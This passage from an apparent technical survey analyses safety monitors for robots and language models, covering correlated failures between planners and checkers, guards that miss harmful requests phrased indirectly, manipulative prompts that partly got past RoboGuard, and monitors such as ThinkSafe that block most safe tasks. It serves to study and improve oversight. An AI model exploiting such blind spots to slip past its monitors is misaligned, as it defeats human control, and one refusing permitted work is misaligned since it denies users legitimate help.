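The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications. In one of their examples, the average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. About 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, and the hardest cause 10% of programs to fail. If failures were independent, a vote among five programs would cut the failure rate by more than five orders of magnitude. Because difficulty varies, the vote cuts it by about two. Getting below one failure in a billion takes seventeen programs, compared with five if failures were independent.

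An experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson soon confirmed that such programs fail together. They had programmers at two universities write 27 versions of a program and ran each on a million test cases. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reviews the results. The versions failed simultaneously far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Even so, groups of three versions that decided by majority were on average about ten times as reliable as single versions. But some groups were considerably less reliable than some single versions, so the average is a poor guide to the reliability of any particular system.

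Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs built by different methods. Each method has its own pattern of difficulty, so a covariance replaces the variance. If the covariance is negative, which is possible, both components miss the same hazard less often than they would if they failed independently. According to *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, when the covariance is not negative, the worst case is the one that Eckhardt and Lee analysed, in which both versions come from the same method.

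For a robot, a different method might be a different kind of sensor. Cameras often miss glass doors, which ultrasonic sensors detect easily, but ultrasonic sensors may miss thick curtains that a camera would easily detect. Suppose a monitor based on such a sensor misses 40 of the 200 hazards in the opening example, twice as many as the original monitor, but only 6 of the 60 that the planner passes. If its misses were independent of the planner's, we would expect it to miss 12 of those 60. At the same false-alarm rate, this monitor is the better choice because it leaves 6 cases of false assurance instead of 15, but a builder who compared only overall miss rates would reject it.

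### A monitor simple enough to be perfect

For most pairs of components, the only way to find the covariance is to count joint misses on labelled hazards, which is slow when hazards are rare. Littlewood and Rushby offer a way around this for monitors simple enough that they might have no design faults. One of them had worked on assessing the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, which has two channels, either of which can shut the reactor down. The main channel runs about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it was free of faults. The backup channel is hard-wired and so much simpler that somebody might plausibly claim it has no design faults.

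Let $p_A$ be the probability that the complex channel fails when the reactor needs to shut down. Let $p_B$ be the probability that the simple channel is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one situation in which it would fail. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst about an imperfect simple channel, namely that it fails every time the complex channel does. The whole system can then fail only if the complex channel fails and the simple channel is imperfect. The simple channel either has a fault or does not, whatever situation arises today, so a failure of the complex channel in a hard situation is no evidence about it. The probabilities can therefore be multiplied:

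$$P(\text{system fails})\le p_A\,p_B.$$

There is no covariance term because $p_B$ is not a miss rate that goes up and down with the difficulty of the situation.

This holds when the two probabilities are known. In practice, assessors must estimate them, and a worry such as a misunderstood requirement would raise both estimates. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term $C$ for causes that could defeat both channels, which gives a bound of about $C+P_A P_B$, where $P_A$ and $P_B$ are the assessors' estimates. They suggest that $10^{-5}$ for $C$, $10^{-3}$ for the complex channel and $10^{-2}$ for the simple one are plausible for a well-designed system. These values give a bound of about $10^{-5}+10^{-5}$, or one failure in 50,000 demands. Half of that comes from common causes, which improving either channel would not remove.

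They apply the same reasoning to a monitor that watches a system in continuous operation, which is closer to a robot. The rate of undetected failures is then at most

$$M+F_A P_B,$$

where $F_A$ is the failure rate of the system being monitored, $P_B$ is the probability that the monitor is imperfect, and $M$ is the rate of failures due to mechanisms that both share, such as sensors.

The argument holds only if the monitor is simple enough for engineers to analyse exhaustively, preferably with a machine-checked proof, and the shared mechanisms are reliable enough to keep $M$ small. A single observed failure invalidates the claim because it shows that the monitor is imperfect. If an unnecessary stop is dangerous, the builder also needs a separate argument that the monitor will not raise false alarms.

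Even then, "perfect" means only that the monitor never fails to detect the condition its designers chose, and that condition may not indicate danger. On American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, a monitor treated a roll rate above 40 degrees per second as physically implausible, and therefore as a sign that a data connection had failed. During a series of stalls, the aircraft did roll that fast. The monitor raised an alarm, as its designers had specified. An automatic reset followed, and the pilots' instrument screens went blank while they were trying to recover.

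On a robot, a speed limit, a workspace boundary or a force cut-off could meet these conditions, but a VLM could not, because anyone who has tested one has seen it make mistakes. Its $p_B$ is therefore 1, and the bound shows only that the system fails no more often than the planner would alone. The VLM may still prevent many accidents, but its builder has to count them to show this. A speed limit supports a much stronger claim, but about far fewer hazards, because it can't recognise dangerous substances such as bleach.

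### Learned checkers that make the same mistakes

The best evidence is discouraging for builders, who often hope that a monitor from a different company will make different mistakes from the planner. This evidence comes from language models that answer questions or judge text, not from robots.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked randomly among the three wrong answers. Errors tended to be more similar between models from the same company or with the same architecture, but also between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. When one model graded another, it overrated models weaker than itself, because it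 marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same answer. A strong VLM that checks a weaker planner might likewise approve mistakes it would have made itself.

Adding more checkers helps less than one would expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. If $k$ judges have an average error correlation of $\bar\phi$, the number of independent votes that they are worth is

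$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}.$$

With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this comes to 2.18. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 91% of the time. The people who labelled the items had also disagreed on many of them, so some of these "errors" may be defensible answers. But Kohli found that shared difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed, explained only a small part of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy expected from independent votes.

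Using a different type of model as the monitor may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with specialised models for grading against a rubric. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one specialised model.

How much a builder gains from less similar checkers depends on how accurate they are. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the chance that two models accept the same false claim as

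$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)},$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the models' error rates on false claims and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors. This is the covariance formula again, with the covariance expressed as a correlation. They tested 15 models with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. Pairing models from different families instead of the same one lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 with one type of probe, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, it rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

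The planner and monitor in the opening example have a correlation of about 0.33. Lowering the correlation by 0.10 would reduce the joint misses from 15 to about 12. Halving the monitor's own miss rate, from 10% to 5%, would reduce them to between 9 and 10 if the correlation stayed the same. But the correlation might rise, since Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. Still, a builder choosing between two VLMs should care more about how many hazards each detects than about which company made it.

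Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without labels. They pair each claim with its opposite, for example that one number is smaller than another and that it is larger. If two models each accept both claims, they must share an error. A builder whose planner and checker can both answer questions could try this with claims such as "the cup is touching the edge of the table" and its negation. The method gives only a lower limit on shared errors, because it misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

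The study closest to conditional coverage is about chat models. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) starts from the fact that a chat model refuses many harmful requests by itself, so a monitor is useful only for the ones the model would answer. Karne had each of 647 harmful requests worded in three ways, from indirect to blunt, with the same intent. The chat model Gemma-4-31B answered 12 of the blunt versions and 340 of the indirect ones.

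Seven monitors then judged the same requests, each with its threshold set to flag 1% of harmless ones. Every monitor caught a larger share of the requests that the model refused than of those it answered, by a factor of 1.1 to 6.4. For comparison, the monitor in the opening example flags 96% of the unsafe actions that the planner rejects and 75% of those it passes, a factor of 1.3. Two of Karne's monitors were probes that read the chat model's internal activations. They caught about 70% of the indirect requests that the model refused and just over 20% of those it answered. Yet their AUROC on the indirect requests was above 0.9, which would normally be considered excellent.

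Combining monitors barely helped. Of 21 pairs, 15 missed the same requests more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Karne traced this to the model and its monitors both treating blunt language as a sign of harm. Training one monitor on harmful and harmless requests at every level of bluntness raised its detection of answered requests from 24% to 89%. Removing bluntness as a misleading cue helped much more than adding another monitor that relied on it.

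These figures do not carry over to robots, which face physical hazards rather than typed requests, but a similar cue could exist in robotics. If a planner and a VLM checker both associate danger with knives and flames, they may both approve a plan to put a plastic bag in a baby's cot.

### What access to the planner's internals adds

Sharing also has advantages. A monitor that reads the planner's internal features needs little extra computation, because the planner already computes them and the monitor can be a small classifier. The features exist before the planner has produced a motion, so the monitor can use them to detect problems early, and they may contain information about the scene that the final motion lacks. Probes on a VLA's features rely on the same idea.

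Separation can also introduce errors. Littlewood and colleagues report that Boeing decided against separate versions of the flight software for its 777. Keeping the versions independent would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, and that communication was an important defence against mistakes in the requirements. A monitoring team that never talks to the planning team may likewise misunderstand what the robot is supposed to do.

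A builder can test whether access to the planner's features improves a monitor. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) reports such a test on recorded drives for VAD, a learned planner for self-driving cars. One monitor read the 512 numbers in which VAD represents its planning internally. Another used only 24 numbers available outside the network: the state of the car, the driving command (such as "turn left") and the six points of the planned trajectory. A combined monitor received both sets. The table gives the AUROC of each.

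| What the monitor had to predict | Internal features | State, command and trajectory | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan is more than 2 m from the human driver's path on average | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
| Plan touches a road boundary that the human driver avoided | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |
| Plan comes within 1 m of a vehicle or pedestrian | 0.705 | 0.703 | not reported |

The 24 outside numbers predicted failure better than the internal features in the top two rows, and adding the internal features to them brought no statistically clear improvement. The internal features still predicted failure well on their own, so they would have looked valuable in a study that tested nothing else. The pattern was the same for LaneSegNet, a network that maps traffic lanes. For predicting large errors in its maps, the AUROC was 0.780 with its internal features, 0.825 with its finished output and 0.811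 with both.

The top row somewhat favours the outside numbers, because the planned trajectory is half of what defines the failure. The other two rows are fairer comparisons because their failures depend on road boundaries and the positions of other road users, which the 24 numbers don't include. The top row also measures disagreement with a human driver, which may be harmless.

How useful the internal features appear also depends on what they are compared with. In a related test that also counted collisions as failures, a monitor using the car's state and the command, but not the trajectory, had an AUROC of 0.753. One using the trajectory and the command, but not the state, had 0.815. The internal features did better than both, at 0.844, but the full set of outside numbers reached 0.900. Advani and colleagues therefore recommend starting with the strongest monitor that needs no inside access,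 adding the internal features to it, and measuring the difference on the same cases. They tested only two networks and fairly simple classifiers, so internal features may still help with other planners or more elaborate monitors.

Passing within a metre of a vehicle or pedestrian is probably the most dangerous of the three failures, and it was the hardest to predict. Neither monitor independently measured where other road users were. The outside numbers contain no information about those positions, and the internal features contain only what VAD extracted from its cameras. The depth-camera results of Pham and colleagues come from indoor robots and a different task, but they suggest that money for separating the monitor from the planner may be better spent on a second way of measuring distance than on a second model that interprets the same images.

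## Checking instructions and task plans before the robot moves

Before the robot moves, a monitor can check its instruction or list of steps for hazards that a distance sensor can't detect. For example, a towel might catch fire, or the person who asked for a hot stove might want to burn someone.

Suppose someone asks a household robot to heat some soup on the stove and then come to the living room. The planner proposes four steps: put the pan on the burner, turn on the burner, wait for the soup to heat, and go to the living room. This plan is dangerous because a tea towel is lying against the burner and because the robot never turns the burner off.

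### Guards that read only the instruction

The simplest monitor is a language model that reads the instruction and classifies it as safe or unsafe. It would pass the soup request because the text doesn't mention the towel.

Such guards can also miss harm that the text does reveal. Karne and Balaji (2026), in *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, took five simulated kitchen tasks, such as turning on the stove, and had a language model write harmful reasons for each. Each reason had an implied, a factual and a blunt version. In one implied version, the speaker says that the cat jumps onto the stovetop whenever the family leaves the kitchen and must learn it isn't her spot. In the factual version, the speaker adds that the hot surface will burn her paws, and in the blunt version, the speaker says they want to burn her. The task is the same in every version, including a control with a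 harmless reason, such as someone coming home to cook dinner. Two language models checked all the versions, and 51 of the 75 reasons passed this check.

Karne and Balaji then tested three guards designed for chat, setting each threshold to flag 1% of harmless chat messages. They also gave a sample of the instructions to people and ran the VLA π0.5 on 175 simulated attempts per version.

| Reason given | Llama Guard 3 flags | WildGuard flags | Qwen3Guard flags | People see harmful intent | π0.5 completes the task |
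|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 97% |
| Harm implied | 6% | 0% | 0% | 82% | 95% |
| Harm stated as fact | 33% | 0% | 2% | 96% | 97% |
| Harm announced | 92% | 98% | 94% | 100% | 95% |

π0.5 can't refuse an instruction, and it completed the task about equally often whatever the reason. When the harm was implied, 87% to 95% of runs, depending on the guard, ended with the task done and no flag raised. When the speaker announced the harm, 3% to 11% did. Karne had found the same reliance on blunt wording in monitors for chat models. Ambiguity explains only a small part of the misses, since people recognised the intent in most of the implied versions.

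Thresholds from chat may not suit robots, so Karne and Balaji reset them using 71 harmless robot instructions. With thresholds that allowed one or two false alarms among the 71, the guards still missed 50% to 90% of the implied-harm runs. Allowing seven false alarms, about 10%, reduced this to between 13% and 62%. These thresholds are imprecise because they depend on so few instructions. gpt-oss-safeguard, a guard that reasons about a written policy, did no better at its chat threshold, flagging at most one of the 51 implied versions.

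A probe on π0.5's internal features flagged only 12% of the implied versions and 16% of the blunt ones. The same kind of probe had separated harmful from harmless instructions almost perfectly in PaliGemma, the VLM from which π0.5 was trained. Robot training may have weakened the signal, but a classifier that used only the words in each instruction nearly matched the PaliGemma probe, so that probe may have relied partly on vocabulary.

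The study's second VLA, OpenVLA-OFT, completed none of its 560 runs with a reason attached, even when the reason was harmless, because its training had never included such explanations. Without harmless controls, these failures could have looked like refusals, and the model would have received a perfect safety score.

The experiment covers five tasks in one simulated kitchen, and its speakers state their intentions unusually openly. Someone who wants to hurt the cat can just say "turn on the stove", which contains nothing for a text guard to detect. To recognize the danger, the monitor would need visual input showing the cat.

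### Guards that also judge the scene

A guard can receive the scene as a camera image or as a written description. For *EMBGuard*, Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) trained small VLMs that take an image and a proposed action and report whether the action is risky, which of seven types of risk it poses, and which objects cause the risk. The training data vary the hazard and the action separately. For example, watering a plant above a power strip is risky, but moving the power strip isn't, and neither is watering the plant once the strip is gone. Without such contrasts, a guard could learn to flag as risky any scene with a power strip. Choi and colleagues report that EMBGuard performs about as well as large general models such as GPT-5.1, with fewer false alarms.

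General-purpose VLMs often give the same safety verdict on a scene regardless of what the robot is about to do there. In *GuardianBench*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built 1,512 pairs of instructions, each with one safe and one dangerous instruction for the same image. In one living room, lighting a candle on the coffee table is safe, but lighting it and putting it on the windowsill could set fire to the curtains. On average, the 13 models in the main comparison accepted 88.1% of the safe instructions but flagged only 30.1% of the dangerous ones. They judged both instructions correctly in 24.1% of the pairs.

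In *CAPSafe*, Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues (2026) found that several models erred in the opposite direction. They gave each model a written description of a home, listing every object and its properties, and asked whether a single action was safe. The test used no images, so the models could not misread one. Half of the 1,000 cases were dangerous.

| Model | Unsafe actions flagged | Safe actions accepted | Balanced accuracy |
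|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.2% | 77.3% | 88.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 97.4% | 84.0% | 90.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.4% | 78.6% | 87.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.8% | 93.4% | 92.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 89.6% | 84.0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 96.4% of the dangerous actions in CAPSafe, but only 19.6% of the dangerous instructions in GuardianBench. CAPSafe gave the models an exact description instead of an image, reminded them about safety and used different hazards. Nobody has tested which of these differences mattered most. All these models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. But guards of this type offer no guarantee, and a builder can't assume that a guard that does well on one test will do well on another.

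Qwen3-32B has higher balanced accuracy, but Gemini 3 Pro misses far fewer hazards. In the opening example, the planner passed 60 unsafe actions and 8,940 safe ones. If the CAPSafe rates held for those actions, Gemini would miss fewer than one of the 60 and raise about 2,030 false alarms, while Qwen would miss about five and raise about 590 false alarms.

False alarms also add up over a plan, so a guard that seems acceptable on single actions can block most long tasks. The household tasks in CAPSafe take about 21 steps on average. If false alarms were independent, Gemini would clear a safe 21-step plan without an alarm only 0.4% of the time, and Qwen would do so 24% of the time. The true figures are probably higher, because many steps in real plans are easier to judge than the benchmark's cases.

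Farag and colleagues sorted the hazards into four levels of severity and found that models were often worse at detecting those in the second-highest level, such as running a microwave with a sponge inside.

A guard that judges one step at a time can also fail to notice that a step is missing. The soup plan leaves the burner on because it has no step to turn it off. When Farag and colleagues had models write whole plans, they also inspected the simulated home after the last step. In 62% of the tasks that Gemini 3 Pro finished unsafely, the problem was the state in which it left the home, such as with an appliance still running or the fridge open.

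### Rules that look back and forward

To find a missing step, a monitor has to keep track of what the robot has already done. *RoboSafe* (2025) describes a monitor in which a VLM writes safety rules as short pieces of code, and an ordinary Python interpreter runs them. The monitor needs the instruction, the current view of the scene, a record of recent steps and the next proposed action, but not access to the planner's internals.

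RoboSafe checks each step for danger before the robot takes it. The VLM lists the visible objects and any relevant properties, such as whether they are sharp or switched on. It retrieves similar cases from a memory of earlier judgements and writes conditions under which the step would be dangerous. For the soup, a suitable rule would block "turn on the burner" if anything flammable is touching it.

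RoboSafe also looks back, using rules about the order of steps that the VLM derives from the instruction at the start of the task. There are three kinds:

- A prerequisite must come before a risky step, such as taking a fork out of the microwave before turning it on.
- An obligation must follow within a set number of steps, such as turning off the stove.
- An adjacency rule requires one action to follow another immediately.

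If the robot is about to break one of these rules, the monitor inserts the missing action and then lets the original plan continue. For example, if a rule required the burner to be off before the robot left the kitchen, the monitor would have the robot turn it off first.

The main tests ran three planners built on GPT-4o in a simulated home. They compared RoboSafe with several other monitors, including ThinkSafe, which has a model judge every step, and AgentSpec, which applies handwritten rules. The table gives averages over the three planners.

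| Monitor | Dangerous instructions carried out | Safe tasks completed | Long tasks with a safe plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 96% | 10% |
| ThinkSafe | 8% | 24% | 6% |
| AgentSpec | 66% | 91% | 9% |
| RoboSafe | 5% | 89% | 37% |

ThinkSafe blocked most of the dangerous instructions, but it also stopped three quarters of the safe tasks. AgentSpec rarely interfered with safe tasks, but it blocked few dangerous instructions. RoboSafe did well on both measures, though nearly two thirds of the long tasks still had no safe plan.

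RoboSafe can guarantee only that the computer applies each rule as written. The VLM may fail to detect the towel, write the wrong condition or omit a rule about the burner. RoboSafe adds a new rule to its memory if the rule's code runs without errors, which does not test whether the rule is correct. Its eight initial examples came from the training portion of the benchmark that supplied the test tasks, so performance on unfamiliar hazards could be worse. The physical evidence consists of two demonstrations with a robot arm, one involving a knife and the other a wooden block.

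### General rules applied to a particular place

RoboGuard also has a language model write specific rules, but it comes with a mathematical proof that the robot's plan will obey them. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, which starts from a few general rules that a designer supplies, such as not harming anyone. A language model applies these to the robot's current map of places and objects and writes the resulting rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "never enter this area". This model doesn't receive the user's request, so a manipulative request can't influence it directly. A conventional algorithm then checks the proposed plan and replaces it if it breaks a rule.

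The proof covers the algorithm but not whether the language model wrote the right constraints. In simulation, the researchers used manipulative prompts to request seven harmful behaviours, such as blocking an emergency exit. The strongest attack prepared without access to RoboGuard succeeded 92.3% of the time against the planner alone and 2.3% of the time with RoboGuard in place. RoboGuard still allowed all the safe tasks. When the attacker could see RoboGuard's internal state, the success rate rose to 5.2%. The remaining failures came from missing or unsuitable constraints. In some cases, the model had to recognise that a hammer could be a weapon.

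In a physical trial, the researchers told a wheeled robot to find a person and drive into them. The map contained no people at first, so RoboGuard generated no constraint and allowed the robot to explore. Once the robot found someone, RoboGuard added a constraint that prevented the collision. A single check before the robot set off would have missed the danger.

RoboGuard did much worse when another group tested it on other hazards. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) found that it authorised 39 of 100 unsafe commands, and 28 of 30 hazardous tasks in a simulated home. RoboGuard's original tests had used deliberate attacks of the kind its general rules cover. The new tests included commands with missing information, such as a request to bring someone a bottle whose contents are unknown, and actions whose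 danger appears only after the task ends.

Obi and colleagues propose an alternative, SafeGate, which can authorise a command, reject it or defer to a person. A language model lists possible hazards and any important missing information. The system matches each hazard to a library of conditions that would prevent it, then applies fixed rules to decide. If the library has no entry for a listed hazard, SafeGate defers instead of authorising the command. This safeguard does not cover hazards that the language model fails to list.

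| Monitor | Safe commands authorised | Unsafe commands authorised |
|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 93% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, asked directly | 52% | 0% |
| RoboGuard | 75% | 39% |

A result of zero on 100 unsafe commands is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. Obi and colleagues created both the benchmark and the initial library, so commands from elsewhere would be a harder test.

Some instructions contain both harmful and legitimate parts. *RuleGraph*, the system in *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026), separates them and plans only for the legitimate parts, so the robot does not have to refuse the whole request.

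### Testing a plan against a symbolic description

A formal verifier checks a plan step by step without executing it. It needs a list of facts about the starting situation, a goal, and the requirements and effects of every action, and it can also take explicit safety constraints. After each step, it updates the facts and checks whether the next step is allowed. In *SafeInferCom*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) use such a verifier to guide a language model while the model is still planning.

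| Verdict | Meaning | Example with the soup | What SafeInferCom does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | A step breaks a requirement or a safety constraint | The robot puts the pan on the burner before picking it up | Reports the faulty step to the model; if the same error persists, asks for a new approach |
| Safe but not reaching the goal | Every step is allowed, but the plan does not achieve the task | The soup is hot, but the robot is still in the kitchen | Lets the model continue |
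| Valid | Every step is allowed and the plan reaches the goal | The soup is hot and the robot is in the living room | Stops the model and keeps the plan |

SafeInferCom pauses the model when it writes a word such as "wait" or "alternatively", which often marks a change of direction. The model then writes out its current plan on a temporary copy, and the verifier checks it. Checking this early is useful partly because models sometimes find a valid plan and then abandon it. On problems about operating a lift, the largest model had already found a valid plan in 84% of the cases where its final answer was wrong.

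The written-out plan matched a human reading of the model's reasoning at 87.5% of 128 checkpoints. A mismatch can lead to misguided feedback, but it can't make an invalid plan pass, because SafeInferCom returns the same plan that the verifier approved.

On 500 standard planning problems, SafeInferCom raised the largest model's rate of valid plans from 82.8% to 93.2%. On simulated household tasks, it raised the rate from 34% to 52%. Planning took 130 seconds on average on the standard problems, about the same as without the monitor. A conventional planning program solved all 500 standard problems, so the method is more useful where no such program is available.

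If the verifier works correctly, a valid verdict guarantees that the plan is allowed and reaches the goal in the situation described. Xu and colleagues exclude from this guarantee errors in translating the task, omissions from the description, and failures of perception or physical execution. In their robot-arm demonstration, a VLM turned a photograph into the starting facts, so the verifier could have approved a plan for a scene that the VLM had misread.

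In the standard problems, "unsafe" is also used narrowly, mostly to mean that the robot attempted a step that was impossible at that point. *SAGE* (2026) reports that a similar check blocked 206 such steps, including attempts to put an object into a closed container, across four models and 38 tasks.

The original soup plan could therefore receive the verdict "valid", because it ends with the soup hot and the robot in the living room. The verifier would not reject it if the description omits the towel and does not require the burner to be off at the end. A builder can add the towel and the burner requirement, and CAPSafe's 41 causes of household hazards, each tied to particular actions and object properties, would be a useful starting list. But the robot must also be able to determine those properties. A camera may show that a towel is touching the burner but may not show whether the burner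 is still hot.

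## Checking planned trajectories with a vision-language model

A task plan can pass every check and still lead to a collision, because the planner computes the exact path later. Once the path exists, a monitor can forecast where everything else will be and calculate whether the robot would hit anything. This works well for walls but less well for people and vehicles, because they react to the robot. For example, a car can safely pass close to a pedestrian at the kerb only if the pedestrian doesn't step out, so a wrong forecast can make the calculation wrong.

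*Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Marques, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that draws the car's planned path on the camera image and asks a vision-language model (VLM) whether the path is safe. Its answers alone miss most collisions, so the method turns the VLM's output into alarms with a chosen miss rate. The method does not retrain the VLM or use the planner's internals.

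### Drawing the path and asking the question

The monitor takes one image from the car's front camera. Software overlays a blue region showing the area the car would cover, with a yellow dot for every half second of travel. The VLM receives this picture and a fixed question with two allowed answers, SAFE and UNSAFE. UNSAFE means only that the car would hit a vehicle, a pedestrian or another object if it followed the path for 2.5 seconds without replanning.

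A VLM's accuracy in judging a path depends heavily on how the image shows it. In *Evaluating VLMs' Spatial Reasoning Over Robot Motion*, Wu, Zhang and Brandão (2026) showed VLMs several candidate paths through simulated homes and asked which one fitted a description, such as staying far from a window. Qwen2.5-VL chose correctly in 71.4% of the navigation problems when all the paths appeared in one image as trails of coloured dots. It did worse when it scored each path in a separate image, probably because its scoring was inconsistent between requests. With galleries of small screenshots showing the robot moving along each path, accuracy was little better than chance. Accuracy also fell as the images shrank. *Guardian* (2025), a VLM checker for robot arms, preserves detail by taking each camera view as a separate image instead of combining them in a grid.

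In the study by Wu and colleagues, the models sometimes chose a colour that was not in the picture, and they often failed to identify the shortest path. A monitor should therefore reject any answer outside the permitted set, and ordinary code should calculate quantities such as path length.

Peng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Brain, Fast Planner*, number the candidate paths of a pavement robot and let the VLM pick one or answer "stop". In difficult scenes, such as junctions and encounters with pedestrians, the planner's first choice was on average 1.64 metres from the path a human operator had driven, compared with 1.16 metres for Gemini 3 Flash's choice. In routine scenes, the VLM chose worse than the planner, and a small VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, chose worse even in the difficult ones (2.27 metres). If the VLM gives no valid answer in time, the system uses the planner's first choice. That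 makes sense for choosing between paths, but a monitor with the same rule would treat every missing answer as approval.

The prompt should supply facts that the image can't show. Agia tells the VLM the task, the elapsed time and the time limit, because a slow robot can look stuck. For collisions, the model needs to know the robot's size and where its camera is mounted. Wang, Xu and Huang (2026), in *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration*, described these facts in the prompt, but the models still made many mistakes about contact. They suggest drawing the robot's footprint on the image instead but have not tested this. The blue area that Marques and colleagues draw does something similar for a car.

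Some models are more sensitive to prompt wording than others. When Wang and colleagues paraphrased their collision-warning prompt, reordered the answers or asked for only a letter, GPT-5.5's accuracy stayed within two percentage points. However, it gave different answers to about one clip in ten when they repeated the same prompt. CLIP, an older and simpler model that scores how well an image matches a text, was much more sensitive to wording. Greer, Keskar and colleagues (2026), in *Vision and Language*, use it to detect road hazards by comparing each image's scores for a description of a hazard and a description of a normal road. When they changed the construction-zone descriptions from "road work ahead" and "a road with nothing unusual" to "construction zone" and "a clear lane with no hazard", the score for how well the alarms' timing matched the hazards fell from 0.56 to 0.31.

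### Reading the VLM's internal state

A VLM calculates a probability for each word it might produce next, so the simplest measure of risk is the probability of the word "UNSAFE". Marques and colleagues found that the model's internal state contains more information about danger than this probability does. Just before it answers, the VLM represents the image and the question as a long list of numbers, $e(x)$. A linear probe converts these numbers into an estimated probability that the path is unsafe,

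$$\hat p(x)=\sigma\big(w^{\top}e(x)+b\big),$$

where $\sigma$ compresses any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training on labelled examples sets the weights $w$ and the offset $b$, and leaves the VLM unchanged. The builder needs a VLM whose internal state is accessible, which rules out most models that companies offer only over the internet.

The probe's output is not yet calibrated, so paths it rates at 20% may not end in a collision 20% of the time. The monitor therefore needs a threshold that does not depend on the output being an accurate probability.

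### Setting a threshold for a chosen miss rate

The monitor works by exclusion. For each frame $x$ it produces a set $\hat C(x)$ of the labels that it cannot exclude, and it raises an alarm whenever "unsafe" is in the set. The requirement is

$$P\big(\text{UNSAFE}\notin\hat C(X)\ \big|\ Y=\text{UNSAFE}\big)\le\alpha,$$

where $Y$ is the true outcome and $\alpha$ is the highest miss rate that the builder will accept. Marques and colleagues chose 10%.

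Conformal calibration finds the threshold. It starts with $n$ unsafe frames that played no part in training the probe. Each gets a score of $1-\hat p(x)$, which is high when the probe wrongly considers the frame safe. The threshold $\hat q$ is the $k$-th smallest score, with

$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil ,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. The monitor includes "unsafe" for a new frame if $1-\hat p(x)\le\hat q$.

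For example, suppose a builder has 19 unsafe frames, and the probe's three lowest probabilities for them are 0.08, 0.22 and 0.31. Then $k=\lceil 20\times 0.9\rceil=18$. The 18th smallest score belongs to the frame with the second-lowest probability, so $\hat q=1-0.22=0.78$, and the monitor raises an alarm whenever the probe's estimate is at least 0.22.

This works because a new unsafe frame from the same source as the 19 is equally likely to take any of the 20 positions when all 20 are ranked by probability. The monitor misses it only if its probability falls below 0.22, which puts it in one of the lowest two positions. The chance of that is 2 in 20, or 10%. The argument holds however bad the probe is, but a bad probe causes more false alarms. With fewer than nine unsafe frames, $k$ is larger than $n$, so no score is high enough to serve as the threshold, and the monitor has to raise an alarm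 every time.

Marques and colleagues calibrate each label separately because a threshold calculated from safe and unsafe frames together could let the monitor miss most of the unsafe ones. Suppose the builder adds 171 safe frames to the 19 unsafe ones and scores each frame by how little probability the probe gives to its true label. The formula then sets the threshold at the 172nd smallest score, so the monitor excludes the true label for 18 frames. If the probe is confident about safe frames and unsure about unsafe ones, all 18 may be unsafe. The monitor would then miss 18 of the 19 unsafe frames while still including the true label for 90% of frames overall.

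The safe frames supply a second threshold, which determines whether the monitor can exclude "safe". This threshold separates two kinds of alarm without affecting whether an alarm is raised. If the set contains only "unsafe", the evidence points to a collision. If it contains both labels, the evidence is inconclusive, and a builder could choose a milder response. The set can also be empty, when neither label fits. The stated rule raises no alarm in that case, though a cautious builder might prefer one.

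### Adapting the threshold to similar scenes

Unsafe paths are harder to detect in some scenes than in others. A probe might give nearly every path that ends at a wall a probability of at least 0.5 of being unsafe, but give only 0.1 to some paths that hit a half-hidden pedestrian. A single threshold for all unsafe frames would then be too strict for walls and too lax for pedestrians.

To adjust for this, the monitor gives more weight to calibration frames that resemble the current one. The VLM's internal state has too many dimensions for simple distances to be very informative, so a program called UMAP first compresses it to a point on a two-dimensional map. A calibration frame at distance $d_i(x)$ from the current frame gets the weight

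$$w_i(x)=\frac{e^{-d_i(x)/h}}{\sum_j e^{-d_j(x)/h}},$$

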